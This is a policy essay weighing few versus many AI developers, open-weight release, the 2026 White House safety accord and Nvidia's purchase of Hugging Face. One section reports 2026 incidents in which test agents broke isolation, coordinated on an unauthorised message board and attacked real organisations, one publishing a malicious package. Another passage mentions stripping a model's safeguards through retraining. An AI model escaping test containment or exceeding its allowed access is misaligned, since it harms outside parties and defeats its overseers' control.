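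If each of *N* developers has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of making a mistaken release, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and 54% with fifteen (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Each developer's chance depends on how harmful the release would be compared with the typical error in judging it. In the paper's main example, the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation). A single developer then makes the mistake 16% of the time, and with four developers the chance of a mistaken release is about 50%.

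The assumption that AI companies make mistakes independently is doubtful, because they hire from the same small group of people, read the same papers and use similar tests. If a shared test misses a danger, they will all miss it. The table shows what happens if all developers make one common judgement in half of cases, or in every case. Its last row assumes that a faulty model harms only its developer's users, rather than the whole world, and that every developer serves an equal share of users.

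| Chance of | 3 developers | 15 developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reckless release, independent errors | 14% | 54% |
| The same, if half of judgements are common to all | 10% | 29% |
| The same, if all judgements are common | 5% | 5% |
| Harm to at least a third of users, if damage stays with each developer's users and errors are independent | 14% | 0.06% |

If AI developers tend to make the same mistakes, adding more developers introduces few new mistakes, which weakens the case for having only a few. Shared mistakes also weaken the case for having many, because fifteen companies that overlook the same problem are no safer than one.

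The answer depends even more on how far the damage spreads. Published weights, a pathogen or an agent loose on the internet can hurt people who never dealt with the developer, so each additional developer is a danger to everyone. A model that gives bad medical advice hurts the people who use it. For that kind of failure, a large disaster is very unlikely if users are spread over fifteen developers, but if there are only three, any one of them can harm a third of all users.

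The table also assumes that each developer has a 5% chance of a reckless release, although that chance may change with the number of developers. Three companies with comfortable leads might take more care, or might grow careless without competitors to embarrass them. Each would need about a 23% chance of a reckless release for the three to be as dangerous as fifteen developers at 5%. The paper's model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but commercial developers profit from releasing, so real companies are likely to err towards release whatever their number.

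Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position share their evidence first, and set a higher threshold for acting if they still disagree. Under their assumptions, a developer should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two developers, or more than 1 when there are four. A simpler remedy is to hold a vote and obey it. They admit that a vote among those able to release the technology would leave out the most worried people, who can't release it because they thought it too dangerous to build. A vote among frontier developers would have this flaw. National laws don't fully solve the problem, since the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

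Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument. Many lone dissenters in history were right, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them kept quiet. They reply that people remember the successes better, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra recklessness may have helped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the objection as a serious concession, because the historical record then doesn't support the proposed remedy.

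### Non-proliferation or resilience

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and hostile states. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats advanced chips somewhat like the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, so governments would record where each chip goes and stop smuggling. Models would refuse to help with weapons, and laboratories would guard model weights against spies and not publish those of highly capable models.

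The comparison with nuclear material works better for chips than for weights because stolen weights, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied and supplied to the whole world. Non-proliferation therefore has to succeed every time, and more developers will need watching as training costs fall.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against limiting access to powerful AI. They say such limits would need ever harsher enforcement and would concentrate the industry, leaving society reliant on a few models with single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means accepting that dangerous abilities will spread and strengthening defences against them. For example, defenders would use widely available AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them. If access grows gradually, institutions can also practise on small problems before they face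 large ones.

Supporters of non-proliferation and supporters of resilience disagree largely about how quickly a defence can be ready. Maintainers can often repair a software flaw in days or weeks. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine won approval almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most people took longer. A new pathogen made with a model's help could do enormous damage before any defence was ready. Non-proliferation is therefore more convincing for biological weapons, and resilience for most cyberattacks, provided defenders get a head start.

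*Responsibility follows control* turns a similar idea into a test. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Otherwise he would put duties on whoever controls each step, such as the product builder who decides which actions need a person's approval. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the test, though he expected one to. The test's main difficulty is its demand for clear evidence, because evidence that a model helps with mass killing is dangerous to collect and nobody wants to wait for an actual attack.

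Gomes tries to combine parts of both policies. He thinks a ban on open models would drive fewer users to unsupervised services if governments also offered cheap access to monitored clouds. He adds that closed models can also be tampered with. Researchers used OpenAI's own retraining service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than 20 cents, though OpenAI could at least shut that service down.

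### Should there be only one project?

If three developers are safer than fifteen, one might be safer still. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AI as capable as people through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A single state-backed project could end the race among American companies, give its laboratories military protection, and pause without falling behind a domestic competitor.

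A single frontier AI project would remove most of the people who could object. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively decided against one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They were unsure whether it would improve security or ease the race with China. The argument that concentrated AI development could enable a coup is strongest for a single project, since one organisation would supply every important AI system in the country, and a government could use secrecy laws to keep outsiders from examining them.

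Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI from rogue actors, but they also oppose an American Manhattan Project to develop it. They expect China to see such a project as a bid for permanent dominance and to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme, with missiles. They think the fear of sabotage already deters both countries from making such a bid. That deterrence would be fragile, because neither side can easily tell how close the other is to success.

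The original Manhattan Project suggests that a state AI project might not prevent theft. Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. The project also continued after its main justification had gone. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat supported the work because he feared a German bomb, then left once he decided he had overestimated the threat. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. A state that built an AI project to beat China might be just as slow to stop it if the Chinese threat receded.

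### What the agents did in 2026

The year's accidents all happened at companies with money, skilled staff and safety teams. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were taking a test of hacking ability. The evaluator METR reported in August that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

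Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

These accidents make it hard to maintain that dangerous AI is safe as long as only the leading firms have it. They also look correlated, since two companies each gave capable agents a hacking test, relied on barriers that failed, and discovered the failure late. That resembles the third row of the table, where reducing the number of developers brings no benefit.

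Supporters of concentration can still argue that a hundred companies with such agents would have had more accidents, and that poorer companies might never have noticed theirs. Investigators also had only two companies to question. But a victim outside the frontier group was the first to detect the OpenAI attack, and investigated it with an open-weight model. So the incidents are a reason to limit who runs the most capable agents, while keeping strong tools available to the people those agents might attack.

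The pacing endorsements are better evidence for the advantages of having few developers. Four laboratories backed the idea within nine hours, which would be hard to imagine with forty. But competition law normally treats competitors who agree to produce less as a cartel. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination. The suspicion is reasonable even if the safety motive is sincere, because a slower race would also save these companies a great deal of money. A government could settle the matter by authorising and supervising a particular agreement, so that the companies don't set the terms themselves.

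### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord in which each company promised four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent committee of the board would receive all the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

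Outside checks are better than companies grading their own work. But the accord is voluntary, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

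At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so each company could choose its own auditor and method.

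Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She has an interest in the answer, but financial auditing shows why the question matters. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring reports, and Illinois requires safety audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent evaluation nationally.

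The accord fits closed models better than open ones. Nvidia, Google and Meta publish weights, and none of them can monitor a model that other people run on their own machines. Neither Amazon, which publishes Ergo, nor any Chinese developer signed it.

### Who checks the state?

A public inspector would address much of the worry about companies, but the government that inspects them might also want to use their models in ways its citizens should fear. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the same day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. A company can restrain a government only as long as no competitor accepts the work on looser terms, which is another case of the unilateralist's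 curse. A single private supplier could refuse more effectively, but it would also be a more tempting target for a government takeover.

The Super Intelligence Force, which now coordinates federal AI policy, is not built to be an independent check. Trump created it in October to ensure that the United States continues to lead the world in AI. Its four leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC, which is also among the regulators investigating harms from AI. He may do both jobs honestly, but promoting an industry and policing it often conflict.

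International bodies could watch governments as well as companies. Gomes suggests one somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. So far governments have agreed only to weaker measures. A declaration led by France promises shared risk assessments and early warning of serious cyber and control incidents, and its supporters include Japan, Norway, OpenAI and Anthropic. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such a statement will never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

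In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, drawing on older ideas about the separation of powers. A court or a legislature could then examine what the executive's systems were doing instead of relying on the executive's account. Access through a closed service would not be enough if the executive could order the supplier to cut it off, as it did to Anthropic's customers in June. Open-weight models would be a useful backup, even if they were some months behind, because a legislature could run them on its own machines.

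## Can open initiatives loosen the large firms' hold?

Open release lets anyone with suitable hardware use AI, and lets people with some skill adapt a model for a small part of what it cost to build. It does much less to spread the ability to build the next frontier model, because downloading a model doesn't provide the chips needed to train one. A parliament that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, for example, doesn't need a supplier to keep the service running, but it still needs somebody to train the next model.

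Singapore's SEA-LION project shows how cheaply an open model can be adapted. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, took a Llama model with 70 billion weights and trained it further on Southeast Asian languages. This used about 76,000 chip-hours, according to figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. At $2 an hour, that is about $150,000, or roughly 1% of what it would have cost to repeat Meta's original training. In November 2025 AI Singapore released another version built on Alibaba's Qwen, so it could change suppliers easily but still depended on another developer's base model.

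### Volunteers and non-profits

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3. One of them was Connor Leahy, who had earlier decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The group assembled the Pile, a large public dataset, and in February 2022 published GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips. The group's work also benefited a large firm, Meta, which used part of the Pile to train LLaMA.

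BLOOM reached GPT-3's full size five months later because the French state gave BigScience computing time worth about €3 million. BigScience was a temporary collaboration and never trained a larger successor.

Ai2, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014, has lasted longer. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published their models' weights, training data, code and training logs, along with copies of the models saved at each stage. Researchers can trace a step in a model's reasoning back to the texts it learned from. The best version, with 32 billion weights, scored 78% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 71% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size. On difficult science questions, it scored 58% and Qwen scored 67%. Ai2 chose the tests, but it used only a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba.

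That Qwen model was itself mid-sized and well behind the closed leaders. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, the researcher Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, says Olmo's performance was obviously far from the frontier, even among models of similar size.

Training Olmo 3 used 1,024 H100s for 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out salaries and most of the research that led to the final recipe. The main training took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixtieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. At the same price and efficiency, a run the size of GPT-5's would cost about $165 million. Ai2's largest project, a programme to build open models for science, has $152 million for five years, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia, according to Jon Peddie Research. Even if none of it went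 to staff, the full $152 million would not quite cover one run of that size.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, Ai2's main funder, a foundation created under Allen's instructions, was also replacing its annual grant with money for individual proposals, and it favours applied AI over costly frontier research. At least ten former staff have joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, GeekWire reports. They include six of the 30 people listed as core contributors to Olmo 3. Olmo 3's method remains public, but Microsoft now employs some of the people who know it best.

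Ai2 still publishes models and training code. In October it released code for training large mixture-of-experts models, which anyone with a big enough cluster could use. On 30 November it released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. Outside researchers can study how models learn by taking a copy saved partway through training, continuing with a different recipe and seeing what changes. Models this small do not compete with Claude or GPT.

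### What public money buys

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a fully open national model. Its two federal technology institutes released Apertus in September 2025. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant of computing time from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers trained the model on text in more than a thousand languages and left out text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it. On Ai2's tests, the largest Apertus model scored 36% in mathematics, compared with 96% for Olmo's best. But that Olmo model reasons at length before answering and the first Apertus did not, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two projects.

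*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a new version that the developers made by training the old one further. The logged runs used about a fifth of the energy of the original training. The project was allocated 9 million chip-hours, or about five weeks of the country's whole Alps supercomputer. The chips OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025 could have supplied as much in less than six hours.

Other governments mostly offer computing time and leave researchers to decide what to train. In 2023 an American task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. The four American companies with the largest capital budgets together spend that much in less than a day and a half. The pilot that opened in 2024 was much smaller than the task force had proposed and relied partly on donations from companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

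The European Union has larger plans. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and wanted private investors to share the cost. The four American companies spend that much in under two weeks, but a public project doesn't have to match their total spending to train a strong model. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run the size of GPT-5's in about three weeks. If a government could hire a team and gave it sole use of one such site, it could plausibly produce a model a year or two behind the frontier.

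The table compares five projects, with compute estimated from each model's weights and training tokens.

| Model | Who paid | Training compute | What is public | Closeness to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | Volunteers gave their time, CoreWeave the chips | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Weights, data, code | A ninth the size of GPT-3, 20 months later |
| BLOOM (2022) | Mainly the French state | 4 × 10^23 | Weights, code, part of the data | GPT-3's size, two years later |
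| Olmo 3 (2025) | Foundation money, public grants, Nvidia | 1 × 10^24 | Weights, data, code, logs, saved copies | Close to a mid-sized open model from earlier that year |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | The Swiss state | 6 × 10^24 | Weights, code, the means to rebuild the data | Further behind than Olmo 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot's investors and customers | Not known | Weights and some of the method | 64 days behind on release |

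The projects that publish the most are the furthest from the frontier. The strongest open models come from companies, which can stop publishing when doing so is no longer profitable.

### Why a company gives a model away

Many companies that publish weights sell something people need in order to use a model, so a cheaper model increases demand for what they sell.

Suppose people would run 100 million AI tasks a day if they were free, and each cent added to the price cuts that number by a million. Serving a task costs a chip seller 10 cents, and a closed developer adds a fee of 40 cents. A lone chip seller would profit most by charging 35 cents a task. Customers would then pay 75 cents and run 25 million tasks a day, and the chip seller would make $6.25 million a day.

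If somebody then publishes an equally good model, the 40-cent fee disappears. The chip seller's best price rises to 55 cents, customers run 45 million tasks, and the chip seller's profit more than triples to $20.25 million. Customers save only 20 of the 40 cents, and the chip seller takes the rest. If several chip sellers competed closely, customers would keep nearly all of the saving. Free models therefore help customers most when the market for computing is competitive, and Nvidia's share of that market suggests that it is not competitive now.

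This gives Nvidia a good commercial reason to publish Nemotron, and it releases much of the training data too. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Nvidia has also made big investments in Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first open-weight model in July. Cloud companies have a similar motive. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to both Claude and open-weight models, so Amazon gains when customers have more models to choose from, as the commentary site The State of AI points out. Alibaba can publish some Qwen models and rent out the computers that run them.

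A company can also use a free model to hurt a competitor. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that publishing Llama did not reduce Meta's revenue, as it would a closed developer's, because selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. He also wanted to keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed system the way it depends on Apple's phones.

Newer companies use open weights to become known. Mistral attracted attention in 2023 by publishing its first model as a torrent. The next year, it kept its strongest model closed and sold access to it. Moonshot's licence restricts only the large hosting companies that might otherwise take its customers. DeepSeek is less typical because the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has paid for much of its work. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that open source was more about culture than business, and that it attracted talented staff.

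Some of the models that large firms release openly cost them little to produce. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. That is less than a hundredth of a percent of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. OpenAI could publish such a model without revealing anything important about its best ones.

### Meta's changes of course

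Between 2023 and 2025 Meta was the main American publisher of strong open models, and many companies and universities built on its Llama models. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. That July, after starting an expensive new laboratory, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, as a closed service.

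Four months later Meta published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and can run on a computer with one consumer graphics card. Its Apache 2.0 licence is permissive, as Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model*. Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control superintelligence, and promised to publish the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. By December Meta was offering a model called Muse Spark Open.

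Users kept their copies of Llama throughout. But a business that builds on an open model usually expects a better version later, and Meta had not committed to supplying one. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the policy can change whenever he changes his mind. He has said that independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, but that would not oblige Meta to publish anything.

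The Manhattan Institute wants to make American releases more predictable. AI companies are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The institute proposes that Congress grant it only to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The proposal is right to target unpredictable releases, but a company could meet its obligation with a model too old or too small to compete with its own products. Congress would have to specify how far behind those products the published models could be.

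### Can open AI leave the large firms in charge?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that open systems can offer transparency, reuse and the freedom to build on them. But they argue that openness alone does not spread power, because a few companies still control the computing power, much of the data, the money to pay skilled workers and the routes to customers. Those companies can also absorb what outsiders build. Meta created PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train models, so outsiders' improvements fit easily into Meta's own systems.

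Apertus is good evidence for their view. Its ownership and purpose are about as independent of Silicon Valley as a large model's can be, but it runs on Nvidia chips, and its developers trained it with a modified version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM software. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) credits engineers from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE with essential help.

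Supporters of open models reply that price competition doesn't require everyone to own a data centre. Xu's *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* calls open models the only counterweight to a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic. Forkast reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 costs $50, almost 180 times as much. The two models are far from equally capable, so the ratio overstates the saving on hard tasks. But Mint reports that OpenAI and other American companies have lowered some prices to compete.

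An open model can hold down the price of closed models, even for customers who never use the open one. If an open model does a job for $1 and a closed one saves the customer another $3 of staff time, the closed developer can charge at most $4. If a better open model at the same price reduces that advantage to $1, the limit falls to $2, and the closed developer keeps its customers but has much less power over what they pay.

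Xu also cites Linux, the free operating system that weakened Microsoft's hold on software, and Android, which gave phone makers an alternative to Apple. Both examples support Widder and colleagues too, because in each case free software reduced concentration in one market but helped build or protect it in another. Linux runs most of the world's cloud computers, and three companies sell most of the world's cloud computing. The European Commission concluded that Google had used Android to protect its search engine, and fined the company €4.3 billion in 2018.

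Open models can also make a country more independent, even if it cannot train a frontier model itself. They give a government the same privacy and continuity they give a hospital or a business, and most ministries need a reliable model more than the best one. The country still needs chips and people to maintain the system, and it will eventually need new models.

Widder and colleagues are right about who can build the next frontier model. Their argument is weaker on prices, because a good free substitute limits what closed developers can charge, no matter who owns the chips. They wrote in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1, when the free substitutes were worse.

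### Dependence on Chinese developers

Most of the strongest substitutes for American closed models are Chinese, so customers who switch often come to depend on a few Chinese laboratories. Mint reports that the American open-weight field remains small outside Nvidia and the start-ups it has backed. In Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, says that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

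China's draft export controls could stop the supply of new models, though neither Beijing nor Moonshot can switch off the copies that customers already have. Those copies would still work but would fall further behind each month, which might be tolerable for summarising documents but not for defending a network against newer models.

The models can also have faults that customers don't notice. The Manhattan Institute reports independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to talk out of their safeguards or to hijack, and says several write less secure code depending on who the user is. Users can retrain the weights to correct faults they know about, but other faults are hard to find because Chinese laboratories don't publish their training data.

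A country can reduce the danger by making sure its software works with models from several suppliers. That protects it if one company stops publishing models, but not if the Chinese government stops all Chinese companies from doing so. In that case it would need an American, European or domestic model good enough to use. Amazon's Ergo, Mistral Large 4 and Apertus may therefore be more valuable as insurance than their benchmark scores suggest.

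### Nvidia buys the main library

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l’IA ?* estimates its annual revenue at $150 million, so the price is about 86 times that. Nvidia had owned a small stake since 2023, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says he approached Nvidia himself.

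Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would support models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Even if he keeps the promise, Nvidia could favour itself in small ways. It could optimise popular models for its own hardware first, or show its own models more prominently. It might also learn which models are becoming popular before other chip makers do. Those competitors use Hugging Face to test and distribute software for their chips, and may now be reluctant to rely on it.

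The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Officials are also looking at Nvidia's earlier purchase of SchedMD, whose free software schedules work on many supercomputers. Neither inquiry is evidence of wrongdoing. Competition authorities in several countries had already examined Nvidia, but Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, found that their efforts had largely stalled.

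Hugging Face is easier to replace than a chip factory. Anyone can copy open weights to another site, and Alibaba already runs a large one called ModelScope. But developers' programs often fetch models from Hugging Face automatically, and people publish their models where others will look for them. Users would probably leave if Nvidia blocked a competitor's models, but they might not notice, or bother to switch, if it only made those models slower to set up.

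The purchase matters more because Nvidia already sells most of the chips, helps to fund Ai2, invests in the leading American open-weight start-ups and publishes its own models. Open AI development in the United States therefore depends heavily on what one company sees as its interests. For now those interests favour openness, because free models increase demand for its chips.

### Do limits on open release protect incumbents?

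Axios reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say stricter scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but agrees that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

In July, in a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition. He thought a ban would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses, and he denied that Anthropic had ever asked for one. He does support chip controls and action against distillation, and whatever his reasons for supporting them, these would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

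But large firms disagree about open weights. The July letter defending them, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that they create competition among chip makers and cloud companies as well as model developers. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter, and Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI signed it. Limits on open release would mainly protect companies that sell access to closed models, and could cost chip makers and cloud companies business.

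A limit protects closed developers only if open models are taking their customers or holding down their prices, as they now do for a good deal of coding and routine office work. To have this effect, the limit must also burden open developers more than closed ones. A compulsory assessment costing $2 million, for example, would add 73% to the computing cost of Olmo 3 but only 0.2% to that of a $1 billion training run. An expense that could force a non-profit to close would therefore have little effect on a company with a large budget.

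An exemption for smaller models would largely solve this problem. Olmo 3 and Apertus each used less than 10^25 FLOP in training, so a rule that applied only above that threshold would exempt them and still cover the largest Chinese training runs. Amodei says he is encouraged by industry proposals for safety testing that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would need regular review as training methods improve.

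A rule that helps closed developers may still be worth having if it keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation. The charge of protectionism is strongest against a ban on business use of Chinese models, which would remove competition without stopping criminals. It is much weaker against a test that covers every developer above a high threshold and is designed and run by someone other than the large companies. In August 2026, by contrast, the US administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, so only closed models would be tested.
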